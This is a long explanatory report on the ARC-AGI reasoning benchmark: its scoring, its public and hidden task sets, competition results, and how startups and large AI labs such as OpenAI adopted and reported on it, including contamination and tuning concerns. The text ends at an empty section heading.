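# Why startups and large AI labs took up the ARC-AGI benchmark, and what their attention did to it as a measure of general reasoning

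## What ARC-AGI tests and how it is scored

ARC-AGI is a series of tests, built from coloured-grid puzzles, that measure how well a person or an AI system handles problems it has never seen before. The name stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, the last three words meaning AI with abilities about as general as a person's. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests and a yearly competition, ARC Prize, which began in June 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. Startups and large AI companies then took up the tests. This report covers why they did, and whether the scores still measure general reasoning now that so many people have worked to raise them.

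### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that AI researchers tracked progress by comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building knowledge of it into the program or by training on enough data, and skill gained this way reveals little about what the system could do at other tasks. A chess program's skill is therefore better evidence of its programmers' intelligence than of its own. A person's skill at chess is fair evidence of intelligence because the person had to learn the game, using abilities that would also help with learning other things.

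Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for the system's priors (what it knows before it starts), its experience (how much practice or data it gets) and the tasks' generalisation difficulty (roughly, how far the test situations differ from the practice). If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. His formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. For a grid puzzle, the skill program is a procedure that turns any input grid of that puzzle into the right output. Chollet wanted to measure the intelligent system, which studies the examples and comes up with the procedure.

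He offered this as a definition researchers could act on, not as the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, one speaker grants that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. That seems right, and it limits what even a perfect ARC-AGI score could establish.

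A fair comparison between people and machines also needs a shared starting point. For this Chollet borrowed the theory of core knowledge from developmental psychology, which credits humans with four innate systems of assumptions:

- objects hold together, persist over time and affect each other by contact;
- some objects are agents that pursue goals;
- small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted;
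- space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

ARC-AGI tasks draw on basic concepts that psychologists call core knowledge, and leave out language, pictures of real things and learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet conceded that psychologists have not settled exactly which concepts count.

A system's score is the share of grid puzzles it gets right. The definition concerns skill gained per unit of prior knowledge and practice, but the score isn't reduced if a developer trained the system on a million similar puzzles. Chollet tried to control for practice through his choice of tasks. Each task in the evaluation set should be new to the system and its developers, each comes with only a few examples, and he favoured tasks he thought would be hard to generate by machine. If developers can train a system on tasks that closely resemble the hidden ones, a high score may reflect practice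 more than efficient learning.

### One task, from examples to answer

Among the tasks in Chollet's paper is one where a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a reduced version, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1    input               output
             . . . . . .         . . . . . .
             R . . . B .         . . . R B .
             . . . . . .         . . . . . .
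```

Example 2    input               output
             . B . .             . B . .
             . . . .             . R . .
             . . . .             . . . .
             . R . .             . . . .

Test         input               output
             . . . . . . . .
             . B . . . . R R     ?
             . . . . . . . .
```

After the first example, a solver might guess that red moves three cells to the right. The second example rules this out, because there red moves two cells up. "Red moves towards blue until it touches" fits both. In the test input, red covers two cells, which happens in neither example. Someone who assumes that objects move as connected wholes will slide the pair four cells to the left and get the correct answer, with the middle row reading `. B R R . . . .`. A program could also fit both examples with the rule "erase all red, then paint one red cell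 beside blue", but it would get the test wrong. The choice of priors matters so much to the design because the examples alone don't exclude that rule, while a preference for whole objects does.

The solver builds the output grid from nothing, including its height and width, and every cell must match.

### Grids, harder grids and games

In ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and a task typically has three example pairs. Chollet originally gave the test-taker three attempts at each test input; the competition gives two. The human results come from small or indirect samples. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people tried the original private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them. It also cites a New York University study that assigned ten online workers to each public evaluation task. For 99%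 of the tasks, at least one worker found the answer.

The same designers released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, in the same format but with harder puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that the old puzzles were vulnerable to brute-force search, in which a program tries vast numbers of combinations of ready-made grid operations until one fits the examples. The entries to the first competition in 2020 had together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly in this way, so nearly half the test could be solved with computing power and little reasoning. The newer tasks have larger grids and more objects, and they combine rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and place each in the hole that matches its shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to carry out every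 step in order. The score is the average over tasks of the fraction of test inputs answered correctly, so one right answer out of two earns half a task (*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, 2026).

For ARC-AGI-2, the designers paid 407 people to try candidate puzzles in person. The participants made 13,405 attempts at individual test inputs and succeeded in 62% of them, taking a median of 2.2 minutes per success. The designers then kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. In the final selection, participants solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore means that at least two people solved each task. The success rates suggest that a typical person would score nearer two thirds.

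ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Each game has a series of levels that start easy and build on each other. The game waits for each move, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

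The score depends on how many actions the player used compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, gives the formula. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI agent needed *a*, the agent's score for that level is

S = (min(1.15, h/a))²

An agent that matches the baseline gets 100%. One that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops a single lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an agent finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions before it gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%. Even with perfect efficiency, it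 could have scored only 6/15, or 40%, for finishing three of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, or run its own tools, without lowering its score, although the Foundation's leaderboard plots the money spent alongside the score. The games therefore measure how efficiently a model uses actions, which is only one of the many kinds of efficiency in Chollet's 2019 paper.

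To set the baseline, the Foundation had ten members of the public try each game. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and took a result near the middle, such as third place among four or five. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished all its levels the first time they saw it, and many games had six or more finishers. A score of 100% therefore means using about as many actions as a mid-ranked player among those who succeeded, and on some games those players may be a minority of the ten. When the games were released, the best of four leading AI models scored 0.5%.

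### Public, semi-private and private tasks

All three versions divide their tasks by who can see them. The 2024 report by Chollet and colleagues, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* and the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* report give these numbers:

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training, 400 evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training, 120 evaluation | 120 | 120 |
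| ARC-AGI-3 (games) | 25 | 55 | 55 |

Anyone can download the public tasks, which are meant to help people learn the format and developers check their own work. Because the tasks are public, scores on them are poor evidence of general reasoning. Copies may end up in a model's training data (contamination), and developers may tune a system until it does well on those tasks or similar ones without gaining the ability the test is meant to measure (overfitting).

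The private tasks guard against both. Competitors submit their whole system, which runs without internet access on machines the organisers choose, so the tasks never leave those machines. Companies like OpenAI don't hand over their best models, so anyone testing one has to send the tasks over the internet to the company's servers. The organisers added the semi-private set in 2024 for such tests. Its tasks are unpublished, but they could still leak because outside companies' computers have processed them.

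Even a private test set becomes less reliable as it is reused. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper notes that the same 100 private tasks were used in four competitions between 2020 and 2024, and estimates that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. A team can use each score to judge whether its latest change helped on those particular tasks, and over thousands of submissions this can lead teams to fit their systems to the quirks of the set.

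The gap between public and private scores means different things in different versions of the benchmark. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks turned out to be generally easier than the private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers balanced the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point, so a system that scores much higher on the public tasks than on the hidden ones may have overfit. The same gap on ARC-AGI-3 would be weak evidence of overfitting, because the Foundation deliberately made the public games easier and gave the hidden ones mostly different mechanics.

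### How systems tackle the tasks

Accounts of ARC-AGI often refer to test-time training. A language model's weights, the numbers set by its training, normally stay fixed when it answers. In test-time training, the system adjusts them for each puzzle, using the puzzle's few example pairs and altered copies of those pairs, and then predicts the output grid. A team called MindsAI pioneered this for ARC-AGI in 2023. By the end of 2024, according to Chollet and colleagues, no system that predicted grids directly with fixed weights scored above 11%, while the best ones with test-time training passed 50%. These systems also relied heavily on extra training material, including a collection of 400,000 ARC-like tasks. Chollet had hoped in 2019 that such tasks would be hard to mass-produce.

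A refinement loop is a procedure that repeatedly improves a candidate answer using feedback. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", but the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already used one in 2024. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of small programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs, and had the model repair the most promising failures. The example pairs supply the feedback, because a program that gets them wrong cannot be the rule. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar competition entry, in which several AI agents write and test programs separately and another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

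The harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. It matters most in the games, where a player needs to recall what earlier moves did. ARC Prize runs all models in a standard harness, which lets a model choose which notes to carry forward, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. It has also tested models with a provider adapter, which uses a company's own features for keeping reasoning between moves. The choice between the two setups can change a model's score by tens of percentage points.

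### Top scores since 2020

The scores below are for competition entries, which run offline on modest hardware, so they exclude the large companies' hosted models. The 2026 ARC Prize rules also require entrants to publish their code before they receive official private scores. MindsAI declined to publish its code in 2024, and the first prize went to a team called the ARChitects, which scored 53.5%.

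Chollet and colleagues give the figures up to 2024, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the next one, which was reached at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. The results of December 4, 2026 come from Faisal's news report *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same ARC-AGI-2 score for Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model. Both of the year's winning scores are also in line with Frieder's entries, which scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards.

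The scores in the table are not directly comparable. The drop between 2024 and 2025 reflects the change from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. When the benchmark's designers ran the ARChitects' 2024 system on each version's semi-private tasks, it scored 56% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The 72.56% for ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system used its actions, not the share of games it won. The hardware also changed, from one graphics processor in 2024 to four newer ones for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026.

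| Year | Version | Top score | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | icecuber |
| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | 33% | MindsAI |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | MindsAI |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | NVARC |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Fields Model |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | Tufa Labs |

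## The report that seven startups changed their plans

After the first ARC Prize, its organisers, Chollet and colleagues, wrote in their 2024 technical report that at least seven funded organisations were trying to solve ARC-AGI. They named Tufa Labs, the Zurich research lab that won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December 2026, as one of them. The report's exact wording matters because this count is the most direct evidence that the prize drew startups in.

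### What the organisers wrote

Chollet and colleagues write that many well-funded startups have "shifted priorities to work on ARC-AGI" and that they have "heard from seven such companies this year". In a later passage about plans for 2025, they count "at least seven distinct efforts to solve ARC-AGI" by organisations with more than $1 million in funding, and name four: Basis AI, Tufa Labs, Agemo and Symbolica.

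Having an effort to solve ARC-AGI is different from shifting priorities towards it, which means cutting back on something else. One researcher with a side project might count as an effort. The organisers probably had the same companies in mind for both claims, because they remark on how many startups had changed their roadmaps just before naming the four. But the four names only support the claim that efforts existed.

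The organisers made similar statements in two blog posts. ARC Prize (2024) called the startups' change of plans "the big surprise of 2024" when it announced the year's winners. ARC Prize (2025) raised the count to eight on January 8, 2025, listing the same four names "+ four others in stealth", meaning that these startups kept their work quiet.

| Statement | Count | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
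| Winners' announcement | at least 7 | well-funded startups | shifted priorities |
| Technical report, results | 7 | well-funded startups | shifted priorities |
| Technical report, plans for 2025 | at least 7 | organisations with over $1 million | worked on solving ARC-AGI |
| January 2025 post | at least 8 | organisations with over $1 million | worked on solving ARC-AGI |

The winners' announcement and the technical report also mention new efforts inside large corporate labs, without naming any.

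### How far to trust the count

The count comes from the organisers, who relied on what companies told them they were working on. Three of the seven are unnamed, as are four of the eight. Startups often have good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders can't find out whether the unnamed companies hired anyone, gave up after a month or ever entered the competition.

The organisers also had something to gain. In the post that raised the count to eight, they announced that ARC Prize, which its founders had paid for until then, would become a non-profit foundation. They wanted ARC-AGI to be a standard for academia, policy and industry. A young foundation with that aim benefits from pointing to companies that take its test seriously, and it still does so. *ARC Prize Foundation*, its profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as users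 of the benchmark. This is a reason to suspect that the organisers counted generously when they weren't sure whether something amounted to an effort, though not that they invented anyone.

It seems safe to believe that several funded groups worked on ARC-AGI in 2024. The organisers named four organisations in public, any of which could have objected. They also admitted, in light of the startups' interest, that their own prize rules suited such companies badly. Winners had to publish their code, and the organisers wrote that the smaller prizes wouldn't persuade a venture-funded startup to do that. They said they would redesign the 2025 competition to address this problem, which they would have had little reason to do if they had exaggerated the interest for publicity.

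The organisers don't report how much work the seven startups did on ARC-AGI. They give no headcounts, budgets or shares of working time, so the total could be as few as seven people, or seventy if each startup assigned ten. The $1 million threshold for "well-funded" is also low. It is about the size of the 2024 prize pool and would pay a few AI researchers for a year or two.

### Tufa Labs and the MindsAI team

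Saying that a company shifted its priorities implies that it had been doing something else. Some organisations on the list may have made such a shift, but others may already have been working on similar problems and added ARC-AGI as a test, or may have been founded with ARC-AGI in mind.

Tufa has the fullest record of the four, and it doesn't seem to have changed course. Its work on ARC-AGI goes back to the MindsAI team, whose members Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman were already using test-time training on the puzzles in 2023, when the yearly competition offered $100,000. ARC Prize congratulated Cole, Osman and Michael Hodel on a new record of 41% in its *Community Newsletter 3*, sent in the sixth week of the 2024 contest. By early 2025 Tufa had acquired the team, and Tufa's founder, Benjamin Crouzier, was advertising the company as a brand new lab for AGI and for reasoning in the style of OpenAI's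 "o-series" models, which reason at length before they answer.

Tufa was brand new at the start of 2025, so it can't have had many older plans to abandon in 2024. It is closer to a lab founded around the problem, or at least around reasoning in general, that then brought in the strongest ARC-AGI team available. Cole and Osman started before the $1 million prize existed, so it can't explain why they became interested. The prize may have helped Crouzier find them, because MindsAI spent much of 2024 at or near the top of a public leaderboard.

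Tufa has kept competing since. In summer 2025 the organisers ran a 30-day trial contest on early versions of the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists Tufa's entry, StochasticGoose, first with 12.58%, with Dries Smit as lead developer and Cole as adviser. In that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition, "MindsAI @ Tufa Labs" is third on ARC Prize's list of high scores, with 15.42%. The team also finished third in the final results, with 12.64% according to *ARC Prize 2025*. Tufa won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize in June 2026 with an agent called the Duck. Faisal reports that it also came second on ARC-AGI-2 in December.

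The 2025 trial contest illustrates how little a win reveals about a company's investment. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), a podcast interview with the Tufa team, Smit recalled that he joined late and had two weeks. He first tried to build an agent that would learn to predict what each action does and explore wherever its predictions failed, but he couldn't get it working in time. He settled for a cruder agent, StochasticGoose, which tried huge numbers of actions and learned to favour those that changed the picture on the screen. Smit said he had only wanted to see how high he could score in two weeks, and doubted that this was the kind of solution Chollet hoped for. The organisers then made the games harder to brute-force and introduced the efficiency score.

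The Duck was probably a larger commitment. ARC Prize's announcement of the milestone prize describes it as a small open language model that treats each game as a coding problem. It writes Python code to examine the board, runs the code, takes an action and looks at the result. Five people from Tufa's ARC-AGI-3 team, including Crouzier, took part in the podcast, which hints at the lab's headcount but isn't a full count. The podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk, discloses that Tufa sponsors it, so its hosts aren't neutral.

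### Symbolica, Basis and Agemo

Symbolica also stayed interested. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the company published a post claiming a score of 36% on the first day, when no leading model scored as high as 1% on its own. In *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, an online discussion of the post, lairv noted that the score didn't qualify for the official leaderboard because Symbolica had used its own harness. lairv added that Symbolica said the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was entirely specific to ARC-AGI-3, as anyone could see by reading the prompts.

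Whatever the dispute means for the score, Chollet's account would be stronger evidence of attention, because it would mean that people at Symbolica wrote instructions for this particular test. Even by the company's own account, someone there thought the benchmark worth a post on launch day.

The work may not have taken many people. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) credits the harness to two authors, Knutsen and Klein, who built it on Agentica, Symbolica's software kit for AI agents. Running such a system is also cheap. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports that Agentica scored 85.28% on ARC-AGI-2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at $6.94 per task. A complete run over 120 tasks therefore costs about $830, although developing the system will have cost far more. Symbolica's ARC-AGI-3 agent also influenced a competitor, since Smit named it as one of two agents that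 inspired the Duck.

All of this comes too late to show whether Symbolica changed its plans in 2024. The organisers don't say what the company was working on before the prize began that June, or what it did differently afterwards.

ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) calls Basis a "non-profit AGI research lab", so it isn't a startup in the usual sense. Zenna Tavares of Basis co-wrote the paper that won the $50,000 first prize in the 2024 paper track, with Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and others at Cornell University. They compared systems that write a program for each puzzle with systems that predict the output grid directly. The two methods solved different puzzles even with the same training data and the same kind of neural network, which is a good reason to combine them.

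This is substantial work on ARC-AGI, published in the year the organisers were describing. But a lab that studies general intelligence can help write a paper about a test of it without changing direction. Basis was probably already doing such work, though its part in one paper doesn't show when its interest began. Counting Basis also makes "seven startups" a loose description, if the organisers meant the same groups in both passages.

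The technical report gives only Agemo's name and web address, and the January post gives only its name. The organisers don't describe what Agemo built, what it scored or what it was doing before, so its inclusion in the seven depends on their word. Agemo isn't on the 2024 leaderboards or among ARC Prize's five highest scores of 2025, though a company could work hard on the problem and still appear on neither list.

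### Companies outside the named four

None of these histories shows a company dropping other plans for ARC-AGI. Giotto.ai, a Swiss company the organisers didn't name, may be a better candidate. In its entry for the 2025 conference Applied Machine Learning Days, it wrote that it had sold its first generation of transformer technology in 2023, so it had a business before the prize existed. By the time of the conference it was promoting itself with its ARC-AGI results. It leads ARC Prize's list of 2025 high scores, with 27.08%. It could be one of the organisations "in stealth", or it could have started working on ARC-AGI later. Whether it changed its plans is still a guess, because a company can add a benchmark to its publicity without rearranging its research.

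Jeremy Berman, co-founder and co-chief executive of the startup Params, had the best verified score on the 2024 leaderboard for systems with internet access. He reached 53.6% with a refinement loop built around Anthropic's Claude. His entry isn't enough to count Params among the companies that turned to ARC-AGI, because the company's product was a service for booking calls with software engineers, and the benchmark may not have been a priority for anyone there but him.

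If some company did change its plans in late 2024, the prize would be only one possible reason. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its o-series models, that September, and many people who wanted to work on machine reasoning would have noticed. In the winners' announcement, the organisers write that opinion about how to reach AGI had shifted "in part catalyzed by ARC Prize", and they discuss o1 and Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof alongside the prize. Tufa described its field by reference to OpenAI's models.

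Showing that the prize caused a change would require records of a company's plans or staffing from before and after June 2024, ideally alongside those of similar startups that ignored the prize. Without such records, the count of seven shows only that funded groups were interested in ARC-AGI by the end of 2024, not how large their efforts were or whether the prize prompted them.

### Counting teams and papers

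Participation is a second measure of attention that doesn't depend on what companies choose to tell the organisers. Kaggle, the data-science contest website that hosts the competitions, records every team and entry. The paper prize takes separate submissions.

| Year | Kaggle contests | Teams | Entries | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 47 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1,455 | 15,154 | 90 |
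| 2026 | 2 | 8,466 | 98,208 | 708 |

The team and entry figures come from the organisers' two technical reports and, for 2026, from Faisal. Faisal dates the 90 papers to 2024, but ARC Prize reports 90 for 2025 and 47 for 2024.

These totals are of almost no use for tracking companies, because a Kaggle team can be one student or a whole research group. If all seven organisations had entered in 2024, they would have made up half a percent of the teams, so many startups could have joined or left without visibly changing the total.

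Not every team did much work, either. The 2024 newsletter that announced MindsAI's record also reported that only six teams had so far beaten the open-source templates, ready-made solutions that anyone could copy and submit. In 2026 the organisers still recommended copying a template or an earlier entry as the fastest way to enter. Some people who start from a template do go on to serious work. The entries that placed second and third in the June 2026 milestone contest were both built on an official template.

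In January 2025 the organisers wrote that "nearly everyone in tech" had heard of the benchmark, thanks to their test of OpenAI's o3 model. Surprisingly, the number of teams rose by less than 2% from 2024 to 2025, and the number of entries fell by 15%. Perhaps the much harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles put off as many people as the publicity attracted. The number of papers nearly doubled over the same period, so interest may have grown among people willing to write up their research while the contest stayed about the same size.

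In 2026 the number of teams rose almost sixfold. Some teams may have been counted twice, because a team could enter both contests. But even if every team was counted twice, 4,233 different teams took part, nearly three times as many as in 2025. Teams averaged between 10 and 13 entries each in all three years, so the growth in entries came from more teams rather than more entries per team.

A surge of interest in general reasoning is only one explanation. ARC Prize's 2026 competition page advertised $2 million in prizes across three tracks, about twice the 2024 pool, and the games were a new kind of challenge. AI coding tools had also improved a great deal, which makes it easier to produce an entry or a paper. The best way to judge the effect of the original $1 million prize would be to compare the 2024 contest with the ones just before it. The 2024 technical report lists the earlier prizes,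 $20,000 in 2020 and $100,000 in both 2022 and 2023, but not how many teams entered.

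## How the large labs took up the test

The organisers gave a count of startups but were vaguer about large companies. In 2024 Chollet and colleagues mentioned only "multiple large corporate labs" and named none. There is more public evidence about large labs than about startups, though, because large labs present test results when they launch a model.

A lab can give a benchmark three levels of attention. It may just report a score, it may tune a system for the test, for instance by training it on similar puzzles, or it may set its research agenda by the test, choosing projects for their chance of raising the score. Reporting a score takes almost no work, and a lab's models can appear on the leaderboard without the lab doing anything. In 2024 the organisers themselves ran several companies' models on the semi-private tasks, using the same simple prompt for each. OpenAI's o1-preview scored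 18%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% and Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 4.5%.

### The o3 demonstration

For its next model, o3, OpenAI arranged a test with ARC Prize and featured the result prominently in the livestream that presented the model on December 20, 2024. The hosts, chief executive Sam Altman and research head Mark Chen, first went through five tests of programming, mathematics and science. Then they brought on Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, to explain the puzzles and announce the score.

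ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results of running o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. At OpenAI's direction, the organisers tested it at two levels of computing power, using 6 and 1,024 samples per task. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell understood each sample to be a separate attempt from the same prompt, with the most frequent answer chosen. This kind of voting helps because correct attempts all produce the same grid, while wrong ones tend to produce different grids.

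| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used | Cost at $80 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $8,880 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 |

Companies charge for models by the token, a fragment of text that the model processes. OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3 at the time, so the published costs have changed. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure of $6,677 for the 6-sample run on the public tasks, with no cost given for the larger run. ARC Prize has since repriced the runs twice, most recently at the $80 rate of a later model, o3-pro. It still lists $66,772 for the 6-sample public run, which doesn't fit that rate. That figure is ten times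 the original, so it is probably left over from the first repricing.

The 6-sample run on the semi-private tasks stayed under the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and took first place, 22 percentage points ahead of Jeremy Berman's entry. The run cost about $26 per task, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one. The 1,024-sample run used about 170 times as much computing power and scored 12 points higher.

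The two large runs together would have cost about $1.2 million at retail prices. OpenAI presumably paid less, but it was evidently willing to spend heavily on a good result. The money paid for running a finished model, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its research plans.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 easier tasks. The organisers labelled the model "tuned" and noted that OpenAI had shared no further details.

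It is unclear how much tuning this involved. Mitchell wrote that OpenAI had fine-tuned o3 on the tasks, which would normally mean an extra round of training on them. An OpenAI employee publicly denied this, saying that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's general training material and that OpenAI did no extra training for the benchmark afterwards.

Either way, OpenAI broke no rule, because the public training tasks are meant for training and many competition entrants train on far more ARC-like material. But training on them makes it harder to tell how much of the jump from o1-preview's 18% to o3's 75.7% came from better reasoning. Mitchell asked whether o3 would have done as well without those tasks. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version that wasn't trained on them, and its post still included a note to that effect after the price revision of December 2025.

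During the livestream, one of OpenAI's hosts called ARC-AGI "a benchmark that we've been targeting" and said it had been on their minds for a very long time. Coconote's machine transcript, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, doesn't label the speakers, and it garbles a qualification that came almost immediately afterward: "we didn't go do specif you the general". The speaker probably meant that OpenAI had done no specific work on ARC-AGI and that the score came from its general effort.

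Both remarks can be true, because a lab can track its score on a benchmark for years and include the public tasks in a much larger training mix without ever assigning a team to it. But "targeting" suggests more than reporting a score, and training on 300 of the tasks is specific preparation, even if those tasks were a small part of the mix.

### The o3 that customers received

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one in the demonstration. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how long the model reasons, and 53% at medium effort. At medium effort it returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%.

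At high effort, o3 answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. It tended to finish the easier tasks first, so ARC Prize kept the result off the leaderboard.

The gap between the preview's 75.7% and the released model's 53% is too wide to put down to luck. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of between four and five percentage points. ARC Prize lists several differences that could explain the gap:

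- the preview could use more computing power than OpenAI offered to customers;
- OpenAI had trained the preview on ARC tasks, but hadn't directly trained the released model on them;
- the released model could handle images as well as text;
- OpenAI had adjusted the released model for chat and other product uses.

OpenAI changed all of these together, so nobody can tell from the two scores how many points the ARC training added. The released model's training data probably included some ARC tasks anyway, since they are widely available online.

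ARC Prize's April post describes the preview's training data, probably loosely, as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which has 1,000 tasks. If that were literally true, OpenAI would have trained the preview on 750 tasks, including at least 350 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, and the 82.8% score on those tasks would mean very little. The December post is more specific, and Mitchell's figure of 300 tasks agrees with it.

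The released version of o3 scored 53% without direct training on the puzzles, 35 points above o1-preview, which suggests that much of o3's improvement was real. On ARC-AGI-2, however, it scored below 3% at both the low and medium settings.

### Four labs report scores

The labs' scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. An xAI model scored 16% in July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches V3 interactive benchmark and $10K agent contest* (2025). By early December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task, and 31% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $0.81 per task. The startup Poetiq raised Gemini's result to 54% with its own refinement loop, but that is evidence of Poetiq's effort rather than Google's.

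In *ARC Prize 2025*, the prize's organisers write that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results that year in public model cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's abilities, test results and risks. They conclude that ARC-AGI has become an industry standard.

The organisers' supporting links are weaker than this wording suggests. They had made the same claim in a December 2025 blog post, and a copy on Longterm Wiki preserves some of the links. The ones for OpenAI and xAI lead to YouTube videos. Video Highlight's *OpenAI o3 and o3-mini* identifies the OpenAI video as the o3 launch livestream from December 2024, a year before the blog post.

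A place in a launch video may well matter more than a line in a model card, since it reaches people who would never open a technical document. The organisers don't say where Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores appeared or how many other tests were listed beside them, so "reported" could mean anything from a headline result to one row in a long table.

The organisers also thank all four labs for working with them to verify new systems. This shows that people at each lab spent some time on the benchmark, though they may not have been the people who train models.

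### ARC Prize Verified

As more companies announced scores, the organisers had trouble keeping them comparable because companies chose different tasks and prompts. Some companies also used the results to promote a product or raise money. In November 2025 ARC Prize responded by launching ARC Prize Verified, a programme in which it tests systems on hidden tasks and certifies their scores. Companies can display a badge beside a certified score. The organisers also recruited a panel of academics, including Mitchell, to review the testing process.

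On the same day, the organisers announced donations from five AI labs towards ARC-AGI-3. The money was for more and better games, technical infrastructure and wider use by researchers. The labs were now helping to pay for a test that would rank their own models. ARC Prize states in its testing policy that donors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over methods or publication, and that staff with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab. The academic panel reviews the policy but doesn't check each result.

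Several of the current rules are meant to limit tuning. Companies must agree not to retain the semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize warns them not to expect repeated rounds of testing to help them improve a model. ARC Prize won't spend more than $10,000 on a run, which would rule out o3's 1,024-sample run. It can also remove a company's results or ban the company for targeting the hidden tasks.

A company whose model ARC Prize reaches over the internet must also earn more than $10 million a month. The organisers reason that a company with many paying customers needs models that are good at other things, which should discourage it from building one just for the puzzles. The rule should keep out systems built solely for ARC-AGI, but it does less to stop a successful company from adding ARC-like puzzles to the training of an otherwise general model.

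The policy also sets no deadline for publishing the scores of models that are never released. ARC Prize tests some models before release and publishes their scores within 30 days after release, so a lab could test a model, shelve it and perhaps never have the score made public. It is not known whether any lab has done this, but the possibility means the published scores may overrepresent models that did well.

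### NVIDIA's competitors

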